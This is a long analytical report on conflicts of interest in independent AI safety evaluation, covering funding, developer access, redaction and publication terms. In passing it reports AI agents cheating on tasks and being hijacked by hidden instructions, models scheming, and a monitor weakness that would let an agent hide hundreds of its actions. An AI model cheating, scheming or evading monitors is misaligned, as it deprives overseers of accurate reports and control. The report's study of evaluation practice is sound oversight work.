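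New York's comptroller urged the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The department refused, arguing that losing the system could endanger the public. It also said it was open to a better measure of accuracy, but that the auditors had not proposed one. That complaint is fair, because the share of alerts that officers confirm on the spot is too harsh a standard. The police also have a reason to value the alerts. In June 2023, they responded to alerts an average of 98 seconds faster than to outdoor shootings reported to 911, and nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

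None of this establishes that SoundThinking has lowered its standards to win renewals. Researchers could look for signs of it by checking whether its reviewers pass a larger share of doubtful sounds on to the police in the months before a contract expires.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

A customer has even less reason to look for false alarms when it collects money from them. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether benefit claims were fraudulent. The state later acknowledged that no one had double-checked the system's conclusions. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the agency also imposed large fines automatically.

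The penalty was often 400% of the supposed overpayment, the highest in the country, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. The state took the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

Most of the findings were wrong, although the share depends on which cases are counted. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives an error rate of 93% for findings that no human had reviewed, which the state accepted. In May 2017, partway through a review of about 28,000 cases, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year. WKAR (2017) reported that by August it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases, had reversed about 44,000 (70%), and was refunding $20.8 million. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

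The August review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. An accuracy score based on successful appeals, like some of those in the dispute over Medicare's auditors, would therefore have missed all 44,000 errors.

It is unclear how much of the penalty money the agency could keep, or whether money influenced its decision to automate. The agency may only have wanted to save staff time. But each false finding brought in money until somebody challenged it, so the agency had little financial reason to complain to its supplier. A guarantee that counts only the errors a customer reports, as SoundThinking's accuracy figures do, would provide very little assurance if the customer were in that position.

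Claimants sued the state in 2015. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000. That averages roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

The contractors paid less. Four claimants brought a separate suit against the firms that designed and sold the system, including Fast Enterprises and CSG, and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The system cost about $50 million. The settlement does not establish that the contractors were at fault, and the state was ultimately responsible for letting the system accuse people without a human check. Still, a supplier has little financial reason to prevent tens of thousands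 of false accusations if it expects them to cost it well under 1% of the system's price.

### Better guarantees for monitoring AI agents

A company that buys monitoring for its own AI agents may want fewer alerts than a police department does, because an alert can interrupt profitable work and leaves a record that something went wrong. A vendor that wants its contract renewed might therefore not report doubtful cases. Since that would raise the monitor's precision, the contract needs to set both a minimum precision and a maximum miss rate.

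AI agents usually leave logs, so an independent reviewer can examine the same evidence the monitor used, which is rarely possible with a loud noise in the street. To measure precision, the reviewer could judge a random sample of alerts against a definition of harm that both sides agreed on in advance. In the example at the start of this section, a sample of 400 alerts would contain about 4 real ones if the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions and about 35 if it flagged 0.1%, a large enough difference to tell the two monitors apart easily.

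A reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 198,000 of the first monitor's unflagged logs to find one miss, which is impractical. Planting test cases whose answers the buyer already knows takes much less work.

Test results can mislead a buyer who forgets how rare real harm is. Suppose the test contains 500 harmful actions and 500 harmless ones. The first monitor would catch 475 of the harmful actions and wrongly flag 5 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. On the company's real traffic, its precision is 0.9%. The buyer should take only the two error rates from the test and use them to estimate how many errors the monitor makes in a normal month.

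The same correction matters if the vendor's pay depends on the test. Suppose a miss costs the customer $10,000 and a false alarm costs $10 in staff time. The first monitor missed 25 test cases and raised 5 false alarms. If the vendor had to pay for these raw errors, it would owe $250,000 for misses and only $50 for false alarms, so it would flag almost everything. In a month of real traffic, the same error rates mean 5 misses, costing $50,000, and 9,999 false alarms, costing about $100,000. Deductions based on those estimates would give the vendor a reason to reduce both kinds of error, and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would save it about $90,000 a month.

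Few vendors would accept deductions larger than their fee. The customer could charge a tenth of each amount, which would keep the two errors' penalties in the same ratio, but the vendor's hope of renewal could more easily outweigh these smaller deductions. The test would also need many more harmless cases. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 500 harmless cases would produce half a false alarm on average, so a reliable estimate would take tens of thousands. Ordinary traffic can easily supply them because almost all of it is harmless.

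## Dependence on access, donors and other business

An evaluator that refuses fees from the companies it tests cannot lose those fees by writing a harsh report. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, and relies mostly on donations. However, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models, along with free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when someone uses a model. In the threshold formula, L can stand for anything valuable that an evaluator might lose by reporting a problem, including access, a donor's goodwill, a customer for another product and the value of its staff's shares.

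### Access and free model use

METR describes its free tokens as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and receives another $2 million worth of free tokens. If the developers stopped supplying them, it could in principle raise another $2 million from donors and buy the same amount. But donations could not buy access to a model that the developer has not released, or to the internal documents and staff interviews that a developer provides when it invites an evaluator in.

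METR produced 12 of the 15 reports on its list of published model evaluations in partnership with the developer. The other three give an idea of what would be left without such partnerships. They cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese models that anyone can download. METR says it occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement, but the list has no such report on an American model.

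A developer can also make an evaluator's work harder without ending its access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. The race to release models probably explains this better than any wish to punish critics, though an evaluator that had just annoyed a developer would struggle to know which was the reason. Axios also reports that thorough security tests use more and more computing, which makes free tokens harder for evaluators to give up.

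There is little public evidence of a developer withdrawing access because of a bad report. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes the closest example. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and shortly afterwards Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access over a dispute about its terms of use. Both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI is a competitor, so the episode is a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a nonprofit, but it shows how quickly access can end.

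METR provides the best evidence that access affects an evaluator's behaviour. In its spring 2026 report on four developers, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decisions. It let companies leave the exercise without an announcement, was slow to contest redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is usually good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. Still, an evaluator that didn't need the companies' goodwill might have made some of these choices differently, and readers cannot tell how many.

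METR, however, has criticised Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate to show this, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not.

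METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. A cynic could say that it criticises a developer's reasoning but avoids challenging its conclusions, though I would be surprised if that fully explained the agreement.

The agreement was based partly on evidence from after the model's release, such as weeks of public use without a major incident. An evaluator worried mainly about access would also have been unlikely to draw attention to the five changed answers.

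Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and any grants or investments beyond the contract from organisations it evaluates. By that standard, METR's free tokens for general research look rather like a side grant. An advantage of a contract price is that both sides know it, whereas a gift of tokens can grow or shrink without explanation. But Apollo can lose its fee as well as its access, while METR can lose only its access.

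AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers, refuses cash from those companies and their executives. But it accepts model credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Because AVERI has six suppliers, losing credits from one would matter little. Having several suppliers doesn't help with access to unreleased models, because only a model's developer can provide it.

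*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. Guaranteeing access for longer could weaken that control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends renewable access lasting several years, including to a model's internals where an evaluation needs it. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish a harsh report in the first year and keep working, although the pressure to soften its reports would return as the renewal approached.

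### Who funds outside evaluations

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing the tests they and others ran on it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

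The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had funding from a developer they were helping to evaluate. A small group of donors, companies and governments supplied much of the money. Some overlap will occur by chance when there are few funders, but the study found significantly more concentration than that.

The study covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the cards may omit uninvited or unwelcome evaluations. Counting evaluations presumably gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a six-week investigation. Mapping the funding also cannot show that any funder changed a result.

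One of the largest donors to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay, estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided about $336 million for AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. The estimate is rough and covers far more than evaluation. METR's published list of more than a dozen supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences but not Coefficient Giving.

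Having many donors protects an evaluator only if the donors would react differently to the same report. An evaluator with ten donors who each give 10% of its budget can bear losing one. But if eight of the ten share the same views about AI, one unwelcome finding could put 80% of the budget at risk.

Short grants add to the dependence because evaluators must keep asking for more money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which looks at evaluation in Africa, finds that projects can produce good individual evaluations but don't sustain a permanent team, its computing power or the monitoring of models as they change. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

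Donors may also work for the companies under evaluation. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this and free model access as examples of conflicting incentives. METR has since stopped accepting such donations, according to its *Why donate?*. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it accepted them from current and former employees below executive level. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors would "love to see more accountability", according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. That is plausible, since an employee who wanted gentle audits would have little reason to fund a campaign for tougher ones. But these donors may also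 own shares in their employer, and METR's simpler rule means it does not have to judge their motives.

### The argument that alarm pays

Depending on a developer for access gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle, but Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that other parts of the evaluator's environment reward frightening results. A story about a new and dangerous ability spreads easily in the press and on social media, almost regardless of how often the model displays it. A headline that a model *could* deceive its users works almost as well if the model does so in 1% of trials as in 50%. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look for dramatic abilities and neglect how a model usually behaves.

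Developers can also benefit from alarming results, which can show that a model is capable. A model that could help a hacker must be good at programming, and one that schemes must be able to plan. Leicht thinks developers have skilfully used this by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in their system cards.

In the threshold formula, publicity and the hope of a further grant act as a bonus, b, while the fear of losing access acts as L. The two probably apply to different findings, so they may not cancel out. A striking demonstration of a model's abilities brings publicity and may not bother the developer, but a finding that the developer ignored its own safety rules would bother it a great deal. If Leicht is right, an evaluator under both pressures would tend to exaggerate models' abilities and understate companies' wrongdoing.

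He also points out that some donors fund both evaluators and the policy groups that want to make evaluation compulsory, so the groups are in effect lobbying for the income of evaluators that share their donors. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is a small example, as he has donated to both METR and AVERI. The overlap is public and not improper, but opponents of regulation can easily use it.

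Much of the distrust concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members believe AI could cause human extinction, and some of them fund or staff evaluators. Critics suspect that people with this belief will see danger in ambiguous results. Leicht gives the example of a model that schemes after researchers tell it to pursue a goal at all costs. A worried reader concludes that the model can scheme, while a sceptic concludes that it was following instructions. But some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think evaluators say too little about the risk of extinction because they are too close to the developers.

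Evaluators and their donors reply that they want accuracy. Apollo Research's norms commit it to measured communication and to refusing work that would misrepresent its results. Open Philanthropy argued that policies which take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, but depend on accurate evaluations. A false alarm would damage such a policy, so a donor who wants it to last has a reason to dislike exaggeration. But promises of accuracy are weak evidence, because an evaluator that exaggerated would make them too.

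METR's publications are better evidence. Twice in early 2026 it agreed that the catastrophic risks it was reviewing from Claude Opus 4.6 were very low, which would be a strange choice for an organisation whose funding depended on alarm. On its donations page, METR advertises the finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, which many people find alarming. It also advertises a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, so it evidently expects donors to value both.

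This evidence comes from a handful of reports by one evaluator, and there seems to be no study of whether donors or publicity make evaluators exaggerate. Researchers could start by comparing all the tests an evaluator ran with the results it publicised. If the evaluator nearly always put the frightening results in the press release and left the reassuring ones in the appendix, that would support Leicht's argument, even if every published number were correct.

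Leicht would like evaluators to be more like ordinary businesses, less attached to a cause, and to let others decide when to hire them. This might reduce suspicion of their motives, but ordinary businesses usually sell other products or services too.

### Evaluators that also sell protection

A firm that both tests AI systems and sells protection for them can profit from its own findings. If reporting a weakness gives it a 20% chance of a sale worth 50, that is equivalent to a bonus of 10, which was enough to lower the reporting threshold to zero in the earlier example. Once the client has bought the protection, the incentive reverses, because a new report of the same weakness would mean that the firm's product had failed.

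On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public ranking that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, and another how often an attacker can hijack them with instructions hidden in the material they read. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally worse at resisting manipulation.

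Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but this does not rule out that it earns, or hopes to earn, other income from the companies it ranks. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models are in the ranking. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL nevertheless got the worst score on one test, in which attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

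The ranking may still help the firm's overall business. Companies that run open-weight models themselves are natural customers for extra security, and they have now read that these models are easy to manipulate. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan also says the cheating rate to aim for is very close to zero, which even the best model has not reached. That standard suits a company that sells security, but it is also reasonable, because at the winning rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 opportunities.

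CheatBench, a rival ranking from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also measures how often models cheat and is a useful check on Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 11%, and that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%. On Gray Swan's list, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of cases, but four OpenAI models did better. Grok and Gemini models cheat a lot in both rankings. The differences need not reflect anyone's commercial interests, because the rankings use different tasks and may cover different versions of the models. But Gray Swan has something to sell and chooses the scenarios for its own test, and because there are only 25, that choice could affect the results a good deal.

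One inexpensive way to stop testers from favouring a particular company is to hide whose model they are testing. Gray Swan (2025) did this in a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models without knowing which was which. Anonymity does not remove testers' general interest in finding problems.

Dan Hendrycks, who has led the Center for AI Safety, was involved with Gray Swan while helping to draft SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. Leicht says this conflict of interest was eventually remedied but arguably cost the bill political support.

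Financial auditors faced the same problem two decades earlier. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so an honest but unwelcome audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain services, including bookkeeping, financial software design and internal auditing, to public companies they audit. The company's audit committee must approve most other services in advance. Accounting firms can still sell consulting to companies they do not audit.

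A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from testing safeguards that it sold to the developer. Goodfire, whose software OpenAI will use to monitor models during training, might have to choose between supplying OpenAI and assessing it. The rule would do little about public rankings, because these cover the few companies that build AI models, while the buyers of protection include thousands of businesses that use the models. It would be more useful to require a firm that publishes a ranking to disclose which of the ranked companies are its customers and to let outsiders repeat its tests.

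Separating the two businesses could also make a testing firm lose some of its knowledge of how attacks work, because people learn this by building defences. Selling other services can also make an evaluator less dependent on any one client or donor. Epoch AI, a research group, says in *Support us* that it charges its industry partners at least as much as consultants would, spends the profits mainly on public research, and discloses sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

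### Shares and job moves

An evaluator's staff can also have conflicts of interest. Suppose an analyst owns $1 million of shares in a developer she used to work for, and a critical report would lower the share price by 2%. Signing the report would cost her $20,000, even if her new employer took nothing from the developer. If she held the same amount in a broad fund with 3% of its money in that developer, she would lose only $600. Shares in a competitor could give her a reason to be too harsh.

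Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The donor Coefficient Giving prohibits its staff from trading shares on a restricted list. A trading ban prevents people from profiting from inside knowledge, but it doesn't by itself make them sell shares they already own. Epoch AI invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has little stake in any one company's results but gains financially when the industry as a whole does well.

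People also move between developers and evaluators. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, leaving in 2024 and later founding AVERI. A former employee knows where a company keeps its records and which of its claims need checking, but may have to judge old friends or a system they helped build. Brundage has nonetheless said that the companies "write their own rules".

The prospect of a future job is probably the greater worry, because an analyst who hopes to join a developer has something to lose by offending it. Barnes says that AI companies' pay makes it hard for METR to compete with them for staff. Kahn reports that the few people with the skills to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

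Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The number of experts this would exclude depends on how widely the rule applies. Suppose 200 people worldwide can competently assess a frontier developer, and 80 of them have left one in the past two years, 20 from each of four companies. Barring those 80 from evaluating any developer for two years after they leave would exclude 40% of the experts. If they were barred only from evaluating their former employer, each evaluation would lose 10% of the experts, and those 20 people could still evaluate the other three companies.

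Restrictions on leaving are harder to justify to the people affected. If evaluators' staff could not join a developer for a year after assessing it, some good candidates would go straight to the developer instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly avoids this problem with a narrow rule, under which an accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. Junior auditors can still move freely, and anyone who takes one of the senior posts can keep it, though the accounting firm loses the client.

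Brundage proposes addressing the shortage with mixed teams of people from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and perhaps a university. Such a team could include a former OpenAI employee for her knowledge of the company and leave the final judgement on OpenAI to colleagues who have never worked there.

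## Contract terms on access, publication and redaction

Even an evaluator with the right staff can examine and publish only what its contract allows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in negotiations on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

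### Scope, access and time

A scope clause lists what the evaluator may examine, so a company can keep a problem out of the report by leaving it off the list. OpenAI's first embedded assessment by METR covers only the company's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed something broader. A fault that appears only when employees use the finished model would fall outside the assessment, although the largest run is a sensible place to start. A better clause would let the evaluator follow evidence beyond the original scope and require the report to list what the company excluded.

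According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo, even within the agreed scope, if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. Apollo would struggle to prove a breach because it cannot read what OpenAI withholds, and because an embarrassing document will often contain a trade secret too.

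As a partial remedy, Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could learn little from one refusal, but if most refusals concerned the same monitoring system, they would know which conclusions to trust least.

Access to staff matters as much as access to files, because employees know which records are misleading. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee therefore can't report a problem to them discreetly. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The assessors also have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another.

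Thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, the researchers' former colleagues may now be wary of talking to assessors. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help if the contract also protected the people interviewed.

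Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for the rule, because people misremember things and an engineer may know only part of the story. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that the monitor had been off for a week.

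Too little time can limit an evaluation as much as restricted access can. OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. The extra visits were OpenAI's choice. A contract could instead give evaluators a right to more time when there is more material than either side expected. This would also remove any advantage a company might gain by handing over a large amount of material near the end of the evaluation.

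### Confidentiality and approval before publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt allows a tester to use its work for research and publication only after submitting the text to OpenAI and receiving written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit the review to those grounds, so its wording would let OpenAI refuse for any reason. METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review, which suggests that OpenAI does not routinely refuse approval. OpenAI gives no figures on how many reports it has refused or changed.

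The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not released it by the day the tester proposes to publish. The public is therefore least likely to read about the tests that lead OpenAI to cancel a release. If a tester finds a serious danger and OpenAI releases the model anyway, the finding may become publishable, subject to approval, but it stays confidential if OpenAI cancels the release because of it.

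In a separate excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI, and a company could argue that almost any detail of an unreleased model is a trade secret. Contracts could avoid much of this problem by letting evaluators publish the general nature and severity of a finding even if the company never releases the model.

The excerpts also include a clause that makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by it could not tell readers that the company had a veto unless the company had already said so. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, but an evaluator should not need permission to describe the conditions it worked under.

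Confidentiality can also make it harder for evaluators to check each other's work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the work of METR's embedded team there. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means that fewer people can notice a mistake in the team's reasoning or recognise a fault they have already seen at another developer.

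The companies have discussed the stricter precaution of barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would keep the developers' secrets separate but make an evaluator more dependent on a single company, raising the lost business, L, in the threshold formula. Applying the rule to individual staff members would do less damage than applying it to the whole organisation.

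### Current terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish, while those at the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the top level. The table compares its terms with OpenAI's published excerpts and its November 2026 agreements.

| Agreement | Access | Control over publication |
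|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | By default, models intended for release; more where the test requires it | OpenAI must approve in writing |
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed claims, models and periods, over four months | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
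| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one large training run | Independent publication, with redactions and possible delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests, over six weeks | Transluce edits its report; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models during training, through Goodfire's software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

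Anthropic's terms for METR are the strongest. CNA reports that METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

However, the levels could influence evaluators. SecureBio is at the lowest level, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the current review. Anthropic says, understandably, that it needs time to establish a working relationship with new evaluators. But SecureBio's promotion now depends on the company whose report it is criticising. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion and ensuring that they don't depend on what evaluators find.

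Payment terms are only partly public. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation but does not disclose the amounts. METR and Transluce take no fee, and no price for Apollo's or Goodfire's work at OpenAI appears to be public. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially. Readers could check evaluators' financial independence more easily if they knew what each one earned.

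These agreements are hard to compare because each party describes its terms in its own way. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. If other evaluators did the same, readers could easily see, for example, that one team had six weeks and another had four months, or that only one could interview staff, though the restrictions themselves would remain.

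### What redaction can change

A redacted report can state a conclusion without the evidence for it. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence behind Apollo's findings. If Apollo then reported that a model had tried to evade its monitors but could not describe any attempt, sceptics could dismiss the finding as opinion.

Redaction can also make a company look safer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They read the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, which included some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

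METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who read only the public version might have attributed more of the low risk to the monitoring. This matters because later models will be more capable and may have much the same monitoring.

METR states at the top of its review that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. This is accurate, but it applies only to METR's own text. Anthropic had already removed the examples from the report under review, so a hurried reader could wrongly take "no redactions" to mean that the public had seen everything important. A redaction statement should therefore cover the company's document as well as the evaluator's.

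METR now publishes a statement about redactions with most of its company assessments, and the wording depends on what the company has agreed to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Despite Anthropic's right to redact, the review included the awkward conclusion that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July.

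METR had no such right in an exercise at OpenAI that summer. It and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the two nonprofits could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI removed anything, or how much.

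Even with a good redaction statement, readers have to accept the evaluator's judgement about what was important. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra says that the study of how AI might escape human control is still at an early stage and has no settled methods. An auditor in a mature field can reasonably report that a company passed without showing the working, but when experts disagree about what the test should be, outsiders need the evidence to see whether they would have reached the same verdict.

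A Canadian government paper, as summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), favours openness except for details that could help someone make a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because future models may learn the answers in training.

Most of these concerns apply much more to methods than to results. If a monitor missed 6 of 20 staged attacks, the company has a good reason to hide how those six worked, but a much weaker reason to hide how many were missed. A contract could list the permitted grounds for redaction, require each redaction to be marked in the text, and forbid removing counts and severity ratings unless they would themselves expose a secret.

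Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. This is better than leaving the decision to the staff under review, but the committee is still part of the organisation that wants the redaction.

The company can also change its report after an evaluator has reviewed it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it examined a version from 11 February 2026 and another that it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version, and promised to revise its review if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinions. This precaution is useful because a company could otherwise obtain a favourable review of one document and publish another.

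### Delay and termination

Companies have a good reason to ask for some delay before publication. If an evaluator finds a way to disable a monitor, publishing it the same day could help an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes periods for responsible disclosure, the usual name for this practice in computer security.

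A long enough delay in publication can make a finding useless to the public. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, a 90-day delay covers three quarters of the period in which people most need the report. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October, 72 days later. The summary described the system as it had existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

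Part of the 72 days may have been spent on writing and repairs, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI was stalling. A contract can make stalling difficult by setting a fixed review period that starts when the company receives the draft. The company could extend the period only for a flaw that someone could still exploit, and the evaluator could publish everything else on time. The evaluator should also be free to announce that a report is coming.

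Terminating an evaluation early is the most complete way to hide a finding, because there may then be no report. Suppose ten developers agree to an evaluation and three would receive bad reports. If those three withdraw unannounced, the public will read seven good reports and reasonably conclude that the industry is doing well. METR's spring 2026 exercise with four developers allowed unannounced withdrawals, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

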